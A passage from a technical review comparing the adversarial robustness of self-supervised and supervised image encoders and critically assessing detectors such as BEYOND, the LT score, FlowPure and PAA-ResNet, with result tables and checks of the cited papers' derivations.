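| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |
| Self-supervised, likely false negatives removed | 93.5 | 33.6 | 19.3 | – | – |

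The two contrastive encoders differ mainly in whether labels determine the positives, so comparing them isolates the effect of labels better than any comparison so far. Using labels adds 10.6 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, however, the supervised contrastive encoder does worse than the cross-entropy one, so using labels to pull examples of the same class together does not always give the most robust encoder.

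The last row shows a test of the proposed cause. During training, Gupta and colleagues stopped treating an image as a negative if its similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.99 to 0.7 as the features improved. Under AutoAttack, this closed about half of the gap to the supervised contrastive encoder and left the self-supervised encoder, still trained without labels, slightly ahead of the cross-entropy one.

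Two earlier methods of removing false negatives helped much less. In re-implementations by Gupta and colleagues, they raised accuracy under AutoAttack only to 14.7% and 15.1%, although both had higher clean accuracy than the new method. False negatives seem to contribute to the fragility, but the robustness gained by removing them depends on the method.

All these AutoAttack results use a budget of 1/255. At the usual 8/255, training on attacked images affects robustness far more than using labels does. A supervised encoder and the self-supervised one fell to 0.0% accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack, while RoCL, which trains a contrastive encoder on attacked images without labels, kept 40.8% under AutoAttack.

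### The same question on ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues also tested public encoders trained on ImageNet, built on either ResNet-50 or the vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and every attack had a budget of 0.25/255.

| Encoder | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.7 | 38.2 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
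| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 69.0 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.3 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.6 | 39.4 | 32.6 | 17.3 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 81.1 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B, MoCoV3 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 27.9 |
| ViT-B, DINO | 78.0 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 51.5 |

BYOL beats the supervised ResNet on all three attacks. DINO beats the supervised ViT only under AutoAttack. Under PGD at 1/255, DINO's accuracy is 14.1%, compared with 27.5% for the supervised ViT. Gupta and colleagues think these results support their argument, because BYOL and DINO do not use negatives. They attribute SwAV's fragility to its rule that images must be divided equally among clusters, which also encourages uniformity.

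The pattern fits, but these encoders' training recipes differ, so the comparison cannot show that negatives are the cause. It does show that the paper's result applies to contrastive and similar methods, not to self-supervised training as a whole.

Contrastive encoders can be more fragile than supervised ones even when their clean accuracy is higher. On UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, the contrastive method TCLR reached 75.5% clean accuracy, compared with 59.4% for supervised training. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255, TCLR's accuracy fell to 4.0% and the supervised network's to 12.6%.

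### A wider set of attacks

Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with PyTorch's standard supervised ResNet-50, using public ImageNet weights and 34 attack settings. Eighteen settings compute a separate change for each image. The other sixteen are universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image. The table gives each encoder's clean accuracy and the share of it lost under attack, both in per cent.

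| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Lost, per-image attacks | Lost, universal attacks | Lost, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 54 | 36 | 46 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 56 | 39 | 48 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 54 | 42 | 48 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 54 | 43 | 49 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 61 | 44 | 53 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 64 | 44 | 55 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 63 | 50 | 57 |

In Çağatan and colleagues' table, self-supervised encoders are not always more robust than the supervised encoder, though the paper concludes that they "consistently" are. Across all attacks, DINO ties with the supervised encoder and SwAV does worse. Under per-image attacks, the supervised encoder also does better than SimCLR. The general advantage of self-supervised encoders comes largely from their results under universal attacks, which exploit weaknesses shared by many images.

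The overall figures are simple averages, so they depend on which attacks are in the list and how many versions of each it includes. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduces every encoder's accuracy to below 0.2%, and an attack that changes one pixel lowers it by less than three points, so neither does much to distinguish the encoders. The list includes Square Attack, which is one component of AutoAttack, but not AutoAttack itself.

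The VICReg and Barlow Twins results may not be independent evidence. Their accuracies are 42.42% and 42.41% under the weaker FGSM attack, 18.11% each under the stronger one, and almost equal under the other per-image attacks. Separately trained networks would rarely have accuracies this close.

### Fine-tuning and other tasks

The self-supervised advantage shrinks when the whole encoder is fine-tuned on a new task. Çağatan and colleagues tested the same encoders on nine smaller image-recognition datasets. With frozen encoders and new linear heads, average accuracy under attack was 40.3% for MoCoV3 and 31.2% for the supervised encoder. After fine-tuning, the figures were 51.7% and 47.6%, so the gap fell from 9.1 points to 4.1. Under attack, the fine-tuned supervised encoder lost 46% of its clean accuracy, and the self-supervised encoders lost 42% to 48%.

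Readers cannot check the fine-tuning averages against the published details, because five of the detailed tables repeat the per-image results for the frozen encoders on the aircraft dataset. This looks like a copying error. The averages may still be correct, since they differ from one dataset to the next.

The encoders also differed less in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. When the encoders were frozen, the supervised one lost 78% of its clean score on a standard segmentation dataset, and the self-supervised ones lost 73% to 76%. In a test of locating people in photographs, the supervised encoder lost 79%, and the self-supervised ones lost from 75% to 84% or 85%.

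### Where the two studies agree

The two studies obtain almost the same FGSM results on the encoders they share. At a budget of 0.25/255, Çağatan and colleagues report 38.8% accuracy for the supervised ResNet, 24.3% for SimCLR, 24.7% for SwAV and 39.4% for BYOL. All four are within 1.4 points of the figures from Gupta and colleagues. In both studies, BYOL is slightly more accurate than the supervised encoder, while SimCLR and SwAV are much less accurate.

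MoCoV3 and DINO seem to give conflicting results because the two studies used different network designs. Gupta and colleagues tested both methods only on ViTs, where DINO did better. Çağatan and colleagues used ResNets for their main comparison, where MoCoV3 did better. When they also tested ViTs of about the same size, MoCoV3's overall loss rose from 46% to 61% and DINO's fell from 55% to 46%. A ranking of training methods on one network design may therefore not hold on another.

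The PGD results differ much more than the FGSM results. With 40 steps at 0.25/255, Gupta and colleagues reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9%, but Çağatan and colleagues reduced it only to 26.8%, slightly higher than after a single FGSM step. An effective 40-step attack should do more damage than one step, so the PGD settings Çağatan and colleagues used were probably too weak for this encoder. The settings also change the comparison with supervised training. The supervised encoder leads SimCLR by 17.3 points in Gupta and colleagues' PGD results and by 8.6 points in Çağatan and colleagues' results.

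Attack strength also helps explain why Chen and colleagues' 2019 result was the opposite of Gupta and colleagues' result. Chen's self-supervised encoder, AMDIM, also uses a contrastive method, but it kept far more accuracy than its supervised version against a ten-step attack at about 8/255. Gupta's ordinary encoders kept no accuracy against PGD at 8/255. The tests differ because Chen's attack targeted a nearest-neighbour vote, but a stronger attack would probably have removed much of AMDIM's accuracy.

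### Differences within one training method

All three versions of MoCo use the InfoNCE loss, so they all treat other images of the same class as negatives. These false negatives alone cannot explain why the versions differ so much in robustness. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCoV1 lost 71% of its clean accuracy overall, MoCoV2 52% and MoCoV3 46%.

MoCoV2 added a larger projection head (the extra network between the features and the loss) and stronger image alterations. MoCoV3 added a prediction head, a small network that predicts one view's representation from the other's, and used larger batches. Çağatan and colleagues give most of the credit to the two heads. But several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the public weights which change mattered most.

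Augmentation and training length had smaller effects on vulnerability to per-image attacks. BYOL lost 60% of its accuracy when trained without colour changes, 60% with only cropping and colour changes, and 56% with the full set of augmentations. Extending SwAV's training from 100 to 800 passes reduced its accuracy loss from 66% to 63%. Judging by these two methods, neither factor seems likely to explain the ten-point range between the encoders in the main comparison.

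### What fragility means for a detector

Both studies measured classification accuracy under attack, so neither shows which encoder makes attacks easier to detect. A fragile encoder might help detection by trace, because small changes to the pixels disturb its features more. SimCat's results fit this idea, since it detected attacks better with SimCLR features than with supervised ones, and SimCLR was the more fragile of the two under per-image attacks in both studies. Testing SimCat's linear detector on features from BYOL or MoCoV3, which are more robust, would help show whether fragility is the reason. If it is, the detector should do worse with them than with SimCLR features.

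A trace detector that measures distance from a class centre works less well when the features within each class are widely spread. If an attack moves an image's features by the average distance between classes, that movement is 1.98 times the average within-class distance in the supervised contrastive encoder but only 1.19 times in the self-supervised one, based on the ratios from Gupta and colleagues. The movement is therefore harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in the self-supervised encoder. A linear detector such as SimCat may avoid this problem because it does not use class centres.

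An attack can also change the label without moving the features far. When Bordes and colleagues generated images from attacked SimCLR and SwAV features, the images still showed dogs. Yet both encoders lose more accuracy under FGSM than the supervised one does. This may be because their linear heads turn a small movement in the features into a large change in the class scores.

Çağatan and colleagues compared these two changes under FGSM on ImageNet. The size of the change in class scores divided by that of the change in features was 17.4 for SwAV, 7.7 for SimCLR and 3.0 for the supervised encoder. This fits the explanation, but the ratio depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving the head's weights would halve the ratio without changing any prediction. A similar ratio based on changes in direction avoids this problem. It was 1.2 for SwAV, 1.0 for SimCLR and 1.4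 for the supervised encoder, which does not support the explanation. Neither ratio measures how far the features move relative to their ordinary variation, which is what a trace detector depends on.

For detection by disagreement, the second encoder's direct robustness matters most when the attacker targets both it and the classifier, because a fragile encoder is easier to steer towards the same wrong answer. If the attacker targets only the classifier, the rate at which attacks transfer to the second encoder matters more.

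An adversarially trained self-supervised encoder would be harder to manipulate than an ordinary one, but it would also cause more false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the supervised classifier of Gupta and colleagues was 95.5% accurate, compared with 92.7% for ordinary SimCLR and 86.0% for RoCL, which is adversarially trained. A detector that flags every disagreement with the classifier would therefore raise a false alarm on at least 2.8% of clean images with SimCLR and at least 9.5% with RoCL.

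## Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

BEYOND, the detector of He and colleagues, compares an image's label and features with those of 50 altered copies, instead of flagging every disagreement between two networks. Both checks rely on the idea that an attacker can easily move the representation of one image to the wrong place, but can hardly do the same for every flipped, cropped and recoloured copy.

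He and colleagues described BEYOND in a 2022 preprint and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They call it the first detector to use a self-supervised model without prior knowledge of attacks. SimCat is older, but it learns from attacked images.

### The two checks

BEYOND makes its copies by horizontal flipping, cropping, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, which are also the alterations that SimSiam sees in training. It fixes the random seed, so the results do not depend on a lucky draw. A frozen SimSiam encoder with two heads then processes the image and the copies. The classification head, a single layer, gives each copy $\hat x_i$ a label $\ell_s(\hat x_i)$. The representation head, with three layers, turns any input into a vector $r(\cdot)$. If $\ell_c(x)$ is the attacked classifier's label for the image itself, BEYOND computes two counts:

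$$n_{\text{label}}=\#\{i:\ \ell_s(\hat x_i)=\ell_c(x)\},\qquad n_{\text{rep}}=\#\{i:\ 1-\cos(r(x),r(\hat x_i))<T_{\cos}\}.$$

BEYOND rejects the image if $n_{\text{label}}<T_{\text{label}}$ or $n_{\text{rep}}<T_{\text{rep}}$. The published pseudocode has "cos" where the formula above has $1-\cos$. The rule makes sense only if "cos" means cosine distance. If it meant cosine similarity, BEYOND would count the copies least similar to the image and accept images with many such copies.

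He and colleagues set the thresholds on clean images to give 5% false positives, but they don't state whether the 5% applies to each check or to both together. If each check flagged 5% of clean images, the detector as a whole would flag between 5% and 10% of them. They also don't explain how they combine two counts into the single score that an AUC requires.

The following counts are invented to show how the rule works, with $T_{\text{label}}=25$ and $T_{\text{rep}}=30$.

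| Input (invented) | Classifier's label | Copies with that label | Copies with similar features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a dog | dog | 46 | 44 | pass |
| The same photograph, attacked | cat | 6 | 21 | reject |
| Attacked, but self-supervised features barely move | cat | 3 | 43 | reject |
| Clean photograph of a wolf | wolf | 12 | 45 | reject (false alarm) |

In the second row, the attack moves the self-supervised features of the photograph, but cropping and recolouring disrupt the attacker's pattern in most of the copies. Only 21 copies remain close to the image, and the head still labels most of them "dog". In the third row, the attack has little effect on the self-supervised encoder, so the features match and the attack shows only in the labels. The wolf is a false alarm because the self-supervised model misclassifies most of the copies as dogs.

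Training the classification head requires class labels, so only the similarity check works without them. In the ICML paper, He and colleagues test the two checks separately only against attackers who know the detector. Their results against attackers who do not know it therefore do not show how much of BEYOND's success comes from self-supervised features alone.

### The mathematical argument

He and colleagues offer a derivation to explain why an attacked image should lie further from its copies than a clean image does. It treats the encoder $f$ as approximately linear near the image and each alteration as a matrix $W$ that acts on the pixels. An attack adds $\delta$ to the pixels and so shifts the features by

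$$s=\nabla f(x)\,\delta .$$

He and colleagues call this shift $\varepsilon$, the letter that elsewhere stands for the perturbation budget. The altered copy of the attacked image is $W(x+\delta)$, and the attack shifts its features by $m=\nabla f(Wx)\,W\delta$. Self-supervised training brings the features of an image and its altered copy together, so $f(Wx)\approx f(x)$. The distance between the attacked image and its copy is then approximately

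$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(W(x+\delta))\|^2\approx\|s-m\|^2\ \ge\ (\|s\|-\|m\|)^2 .$$

He and colleagues assume that $\|s\|$ is much larger than the shift from random noise, and that altering the image weakens the attack, so that $\|m\|<\|s\|$. They conclude that the distance can be much larger for an adversarial image than for a clean one.

The minimum squared distance between an attacked image and its altered copy depends on how much the alteration weakens the attack. If $\|s\|=1$ and $\|m\|=0.5$, the squared distance is at least 0.25. If $\|m\|=0.95$, the minimum is only 0.0025. A clean image whose copy lies 0.1 away has a squared distance of 0.01, so the bound does not separate the attacked image from the clean one. The actual distance could still be large, because the minimum is reached only when $s$ and $m$ point the same way. If they are at right angles, $\|s\|=1$ and $\|m\|=0.95$ give a squared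 distance of 1.90.

The assumption about $\|s\|$ is also uncertain. He and colleagues justify it by noting that adversarial examples often transfer between models, but Li and colleagues found that attacks on supervised networks transferred poorly to self-supervised encoders. Such attacks may still shift the features, but the derivation does not establish by how much.

The invariance encouraged by self-supervised training does not by itself explain why the similarity check detects attacks. If an alteration left an encoder's features unchanged, so that $f(Wz)=f(z)$ for every image $z$, an attacked image's features would match those of its copy exactly and the check would detect nothing. He et al. avoid this result by assuming that $\nabla f(Wx)\approx\nabla f(x)$. But if the features are unchanged for all images near $x$, the chain rule gives $\nabla f(Wx)\,W=\nabla f(x)$, and hence $m=s$.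 BEYOND therefore needs an encoder whose features stay the same when a clean image is altered but change when an attacked image is altered in the same way. Real encoders may well behave like this, since they train on clean images.

Under the linear approximation, doubling the perturbation doubles both $s$ and $m$ and quadruples the bound, so larger attacks should be easier to detect. But in their 2022 preprint, He and colleagues report that BEYOND detects small perturbations better, though it still does well on large ones. The label check may explain this, because a stronger perturbation is more likely to survive the alterations and change the self-supervised labels too.

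### Does the argument require self-supervision?

The derivation uses self-supervised training only to justify $f(Wx)\approx f(x)$ and the matching assumption about gradients. The rest applies to any encoder if the attack changes its features and altering the image weakens that change.

A supervised encoder trained with the same flips, crops and colour changes could plausibly meet the same condition, because supervised training pulls the images of a class together and all copies of an image belong to the same class. However, cross-entropy only directly rewards classifying each copy correctly, not giving all copies the same features. Supervised contrastive training, which Gupta and colleagues tested, goes further by explicitly counting an altered view of the same image as a positive.

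Replacing SimSiam with a separate supervised encoder could help the similarity check but weaken the label check. Attacks would probably transfer more easily to the supervised encoder, as they did between the supervised networks of Li and colleagues. The label check would then detect fewer attacks, because the encoder would more often make the same mistake as the classifier. If the attacks also shifted the encoder's features further, the similarity check would have a larger change to detect. The derivation does not show which effect would be larger.

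### Choosing the alterations

He and colleagues also derive a test for useful alterations. Let $C$ be the encoder with its classification head. They want the altered copy of an attacked image to keep a prediction closer to the true class than to the attacker's class, and derive the condition

$$\|\nabla C(Wx)\,W\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt2}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget again. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD at 8/255, rotation met the condition in 99.9% of cases and colour changes in 99.0%. Resizing met it in 74.0%, cropping and greyscale in about 41%, and horizontal and vertical flips in 25.9% each. The combination used to train self-supervised models met it in 99.7%.

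However, the condition mixes two norms. Its derivation assumes that the Euclidean size of the perturbation is at most $\varepsilon$, but the PGD budget limits the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the Euclidean size can reach $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, which is 55 times the assumed limit. With this correction, the right-hand side falls from 22.5 to 0.41. An alteration can therefore meet the published condition without neutralising the attack.

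It may still be useful for ranking alterations. The average AUC over four attacks was 97.1% with colour changes, resizing and rotation, and 92.6% with greyscale, cropping and both kinds of flip. The better set includes rotation, which is not used in training SimSiam, so BEYOND can work with at least some alterations that the encoder was not trained to ignore.

Alterations that bring in other images work less well. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and Mixup blends two whole images. At the gentlest setting that He and colleagues tried, the average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% with CutMix and 89.9% with Mixup, compared with 99.1% for the usual alterations. They attribute the difference to CutMix and Mixup changing the features of clean images more. This explanation is consistent with the requirement that a clean image's features stay close to those of its copies, but a supervised encoder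 would face the same problem.

### Results against unaware attackers

In BEYOND's main results on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 as the attacked classifier, the AUC was 98.9% on FGSM, 99.3% on PGD, 99.2% on Carlini–Wagner, 99.2% on AutoAttack and 99.3% on Square Attack. On ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121, it was 97.6% on FGSM, 96.3% on PGD and 95.5% on Carlini–Wagner. The PGD budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) was below the usual 8/255, while the FGSM budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) was above it.

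These results look better when measured by AUC than by detection rates at realistic thresholds. The table below gives the percentage of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate, then at 3%. All attacks have a budget of 8/255, and they target a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2 / 76.4 | 89.8 / 81.9 | 61.1 / 51.7 |
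| PGD | 82.8 / 69.5 | 85.9 / 76.0 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.5 / 85.3 | 92.0 / 84.3 | 76.7 / 68.5 |
| AutoAttack | 93.4 / 88.3 | 90.9 / 83.9 | 84.3 / 72.1 |

On CIFAR-10, BEYOND misses about one PGD image in six at a 5% false-positive rate and nearly one in three at 3%. These miss rates limit its AUC to 98.7%, even if it catches every attack at false-positive rates above 5%. The published 99.3% therefore depends on the smaller budget, the different classifier, or both.

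On ImageNet, BEYOND's detection rate ranges from 61% on FGSM to 90% on PGD, although FGSM is the cruder attack. He and colleagues do not explain the low FGSM rate. The self-supervised model's labels may be part of the difficulty. On at least 12.56% of clean images, the classifier is right and the self-supervised model is wrong, so BEYOND has to accept at least 60% of these images to keep false positives at 5%. That requires a lenient label threshold, which also lets more attacked images pass. But the same mismatch affects at least 9.3% of clean images on CIFAR-100, where BEYOND detects at least 86% of attacked images for every attack.

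The results hold for other ways of measuring the perturbation. Against versions of AutoAttack bounded in $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values), the AUC stayed between 99.07% and 99.18% on CIFAR-10 and between 97.14% and 97.26% on ImageNet. When He and colleagues varied the number of copies from 5 to 80, detection of PGD improved little beyond 50 copies.

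BEYOND seems to catch a smaller share of successful attacks when the classifier has been trained on attacked images. He and colleagues added it to four such CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured robust accuracy, which counts both correct predictions and caught attacks as successes. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 62–66% to 81–84%. For the first classifier, it rose from 66.2% to 84.4%. If a rejected attack always counts as a success, BEYOND caught 54% of the images that this classifier got wrong (18.2 of 33.8 percentage points). For an ordinary classifier, it caught 93% of AutoAttack images. The 54% is only a rough estimate because the paper does not define robust accuracy exactly and some of the errors would have occurred without an attack.

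He and colleagues also report that BEYOND slightly raises these classifiers' accuracy on clean images, for instance from 92.2% to 92.8%. But their measure counts a misclassified clean image as a success if BEYOND rejects it. A detector can't correct a label, so the gain does not mean that the system gives more correct answers.

### Five self-supervised encoders compared

He and colleagues tested BEYOND with five self-supervised encoders on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the four attacks in AutoAttack. It also shows the PGD result on CIFAR-10 separately.

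| Encoder | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 98.4 | – |
| SimSiam | 96.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.4 |
| BYOL | 94.6 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| SwAV | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.6 | – |
| DeepCluster v2 | 89.3 | 94.3 | – | – |

MoCoV3 works best on both CIFAR datasets, and the two clustering methods, SwAV and DeepCluster, have the lowest averages. But SwAV is close to BYOL and beats it at detecting PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, so only DeepCluster is clearly weaker. He et al. attribute the clustering methods' weakness to their training task, which matches each image to a cluster centre. The other methods directly train an image and its altered view to have similar representations.

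If this explanation is right, there is reason to expect a supervised encoder to do worse than SimSiam, because supervised training also assigns images to groups and doesn't directly reward similar features for two views of an image. DeepCluster is the closest of the five to supervised training, except that an algorithm, not people, defines the groups. The comparison is suggestive at best, because DeepCluster may have had a less accurate classification head. He and colleagues report clean accuracy only for SimSiam, so the effect of the labels cannot be separated from the effect of the features.

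The BEYOND paper also concludes that the method does not depend on the encoder's architecture, because its MoCoV3 encoder, which it describes as a vision transformer, scores highly. But the caption to the results lists a ResNet-18 for every CIFAR encoder, so this conclusion is unreliable.

### The missing supervised comparison

In the abstract, He and colleagues say they chose a self-supervised model for its "highly informative representation capacity compared to supervised learning models". They don't test this by running a supervised encoder through the same procedure in either the ICML paper or the main text of the 2022 preprint. They repeat the claim alongside the CIFAR-10 results on their project page, also without such a test. In their experiments, they replace SimSiam with other self-supervised encoders, or BEYOND with other detectors.

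BEYOND's success does not by itself show that self-supervision helps, because any second network may resist an attack made for the first. A direct test would replace SimSiam with a separate supervised ResNet-18 trained with the same alterations, and keep the copies, the two checks and the false-positive rate unchanged.

The closest existing comparisons use features from the attacked classifier itself. He and colleagues ran the method of Mao and colleagues as a baseline. It also compares altered copies of an image, through a contrastive loss, but its features come from the supervised classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* measures how the classifier's own predictions change when the detector alters the image. It learns up to six alterations from clean images, starting from ones that change nothing, and computes

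$$\mathrm{LT}(x)=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\log\frac{H(x)\,\Delta\ell_g(x)}{\Delta z_g(x)} .$$

Here $G$ is the number of alterations, $\Delta\ell_g$ is the change in the prediction under alteration $g$, and $\Delta z_g$ is the average change in the intermediate features. $H$ is the entropy of the original prediction, which is high when the classifier is uncertain. The formula leaves out small constants that prevent division by zero. A high score indicates an attack.

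The table gives the AUC in per cent for all three detectors, with the same classifiers and, for FGSM and PGD, the same budgets.

| Dataset and attack | BEYOND | LT score | Mao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 98.9 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.3 | 98.6 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.2 | 97.1 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 99.3 | 97.5 | 85.8 |
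| ImageNet, FGSM | 97.6 | 96.2 | – |
| ImageNet, PGD | 96.3 | 97.9 | – |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 95.5 | 94.1 | – |

BEYOND performs far better than Mao and colleagues' method but only slightly better than the LT score, which beats it on two of the eight tests. The LT results show that a detector can compare an image with altered copies of itself and do almost as well as BEYOND without a self-supervised encoder. The low scores for Mao and colleagues' method are less informative, because it was designed to repair images and He and colleagues do not explain how they turned it into a detector.

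The LT score differs from BEYOND in more than its use of a supervised encoder. BEYOND treats a large change in features as a sign of attack, while LT divides by that change, so a larger change makes an image look less suspicious. LT mainly tests whether the prediction is stable. It also uses the classifier's own features, which a successful attack has to alter.

Using the attacked classifier also saves memory. According to *A Few Large Shifts*, BEYOND adds 11.9 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 it protects. The paper's own detector adds 1.5 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110, including the modules for its reconstruction test.

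### BEYOND as a baseline in later work

The BEYOND scores in *A Few Large Shifts* repeat the AUCs that He and colleagues had published, so they are not new evidence. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) evidently ran BEYOND themselves for *FlowPure*, since they attacked a different classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their main text does not report BEYOND with a supervised encoder either.

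*FlowPure* is mainly a method for removing perturbations. It trains a network to move attacked images towards their clean originals in small steps, and as a detector it measures how large the first step would be:

$$\|v(0,x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $v(0,x)$ is the direction and speed with which the network would start to move image $x$. Clean images should need little correction, so a large value indicates an attack.

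FlowPure detected PGD attacks almost perfectly and outperformed BEYOND at every perturbation size, especially at low false-positive rates. BEYOND was generally better on Carlini–Wagner attacks, except at very low false-positive rates on CIFAR-100. Collaert and colleagues attribute BEYOND's success on these smaller perturbations to its use of altered copies. They describe the detection results as preliminary. The comparison also favours FlowPure, because they trained it on the kind of attack used in the test, whereas BEYOND's thresholds can be set using only clean images.

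Collaert and colleagues also found that BEYOND's detection of PGD levelled off or fell slightly as the perturbation grew, while FlowPure's improved. This agrees with the preprint's finding that BEYOND detects small perturbations better. It is also further evidence against using the linear derivation to predict how well BEYOND detects larger perturbations.

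## Detection on unfamiliar datasets

Most of the tests so far used the same dataset to set up the detector and to evaluate it. In use, a detector also receives clean images from other sources, and it can flag these as adversarial even when there is no attack. In the two-class Mahalanobis example, a threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of clean images. If clean images from a new source spread 30% more widely around their class mean in every direction, the same threshold flags 17% of them.

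Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a self-supervised encoder. They compared it with other self-supervised encoders and with four detection methods that they call supervised. The best self-supervised encoders held up better on unfamiliar datasets than the supervised methods did. But the methods differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about the effect of training with class labels.

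### Three training losses

The encoder, PAA-ResNet (parallel axial attention), is a ResNet-50 in which attention layers replace some of the convolutions. One attention layer works along the height of the image and the other along its width, in parallel. The encoder comes in three sizes, S, M and L. It is trained on clean, unlabelled images with the sum of three equally weighted losses.

The pixel-mapping loss differs from InfoNCE mainly in how the two altered views are chosen. SimCLR draws the alterations at random, whereas Li, Angelov and Suri choose the pair that makes the loss highest for each image, so the network trains on the hardest matches.

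The prototype loss groups similar images. A prototype is a representative image at a local peak in the density of the data. The loss pulls each image's features $v_i$ towards those of its own prototype $p$ and away from other prototypes, with a temperature that depends on the cluster:

$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|p-v_i\|_2}{n\log(n+\beta)},\qquad \beta=10 .$$

For a cluster of 100 images, $\gamma$ is about 0.11 when their average distance from the prototype is 0.5, and about 0.04 when it is 0.2. The aim is to pull the members of loose clusters in harder, so that all clusters end up about equally tight.

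The instance loss separates images that share a prototype, which the encoder could otherwise treat as interchangeable. It uses a "discrimination bank" that stores up to ten images' features for each prototype. The published formula seems to lack a minus sign and a logarithm. As printed, the loss rises when an image matches its own stored features, so minimising it would do the opposite of what the text describes.

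The most controlled results in the paper come from training the same network with different combinations of these losses. On ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings and other stylised versions of ImageNet classes, the share of attacked images detected was 63.5% with plain InfoNCE, 68.9% with pixel mapping alone, 82.8% with pixel mapping and prototypes, and 86.8% with all three losses. The choice of self-supervised task therefore changed the detection rate by 23 points. Li, Angelov and Suri did not train the same network on class labels, so these results do not show how much the absence of labels matters.

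### From features to a verdict

After training, Li, Angelov and Suri discard the bank and the layers used for the prototype and instance losses. The remaining network turns an image into 128 numbers. Neither the paper nor a shorter version, *Robust Self-Supervised Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024), makes clear how these numbers are used to decide whether the image is clean or attacked.

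The obvious detection methods don't fit the paper's description well. A linear detector like SimCat's would need attacked images for training, but the paper lists needing only unlabelled normal images as an advantage. Measuring the distance to the nearest prototype would require the prototypes, which are stored in the discarded bank. DINOv2 and MAE also output features rather than verdicts, so it's unclear how they were used for detection either. The main text doesn't name the attacked classifier, so we can't tell whether the detectors picked up traces of the attack or disagreement with the classifier.

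The 2024 paper also defines its measure loosely. It reports a "detection rate" for clean and for attacked images, which most naturally means the share of clean images passed and the share of attacked images flagged. An earlier paper from the same group, *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks* (Soares, Angelov and Suri, 2022), defined the detection rate as the share of all images judged correctly. It also listed scores for ordinary classifiers that had no detector, which can only be classification accuracies. The first reading is likelier for the 2024 paper, and the discussion below uses it.

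### The first comparison

For the first comparison, Li, Angelov and Suri trained their encoder on 50,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000 images each from ImageNet-R, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They re-implemented the four supervised methods (DTBA, sim-DNN, TS and ESMAF) and trained them on the same data. The self-supervised encoders, including MAE and DINOv2 (a much larger successor to DINO), were already trained. The paper describes two other detectors, SimCat and TLC, as unsupervised.

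Each cell gives the percentage of clean images, then of attacked images, that the method judged correctly, averaged over seven attacks.

| Method | Parameters | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA-ResNet-L | 46 million | 93.8 / 86.8 | 94.8 / 89.0 | 91.7 / 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 1.0 billion | 92.5 / 82.8 | 94.3 / 86.7 | 91.7 / 83.9 |
| MAE | 308 million | 88.4 / 72.0 | 89.9 / 74.2 | 88.9 / 73.5 |
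| SimCat | 28 million | 85.1 / 72.9 | 88.0 / 77.3 | 82.6 / 70.1 |
| TLC | 28 million | 83.5 / 71.7 | 84.9 / 72.4 | 80.8 / 71.5 |
| DTBA | 554 million | 84.2 / 62.3 | 87.0 / 74.1 | 85.3 / 68.8 |
| sim-DNN | 664 million | 79.2 / 60.3 | 82.0 / 65.7 | 80.6 / 62.2 |
| TS | 37 million | 78.0 / 57.6 | 89.7 / 59.5 | 76.7 / 56.8 |
| ESMAF | 171 million | 69.8 / 53.7 | 73.8 / 56.4 | 75.4 / 55.6 |

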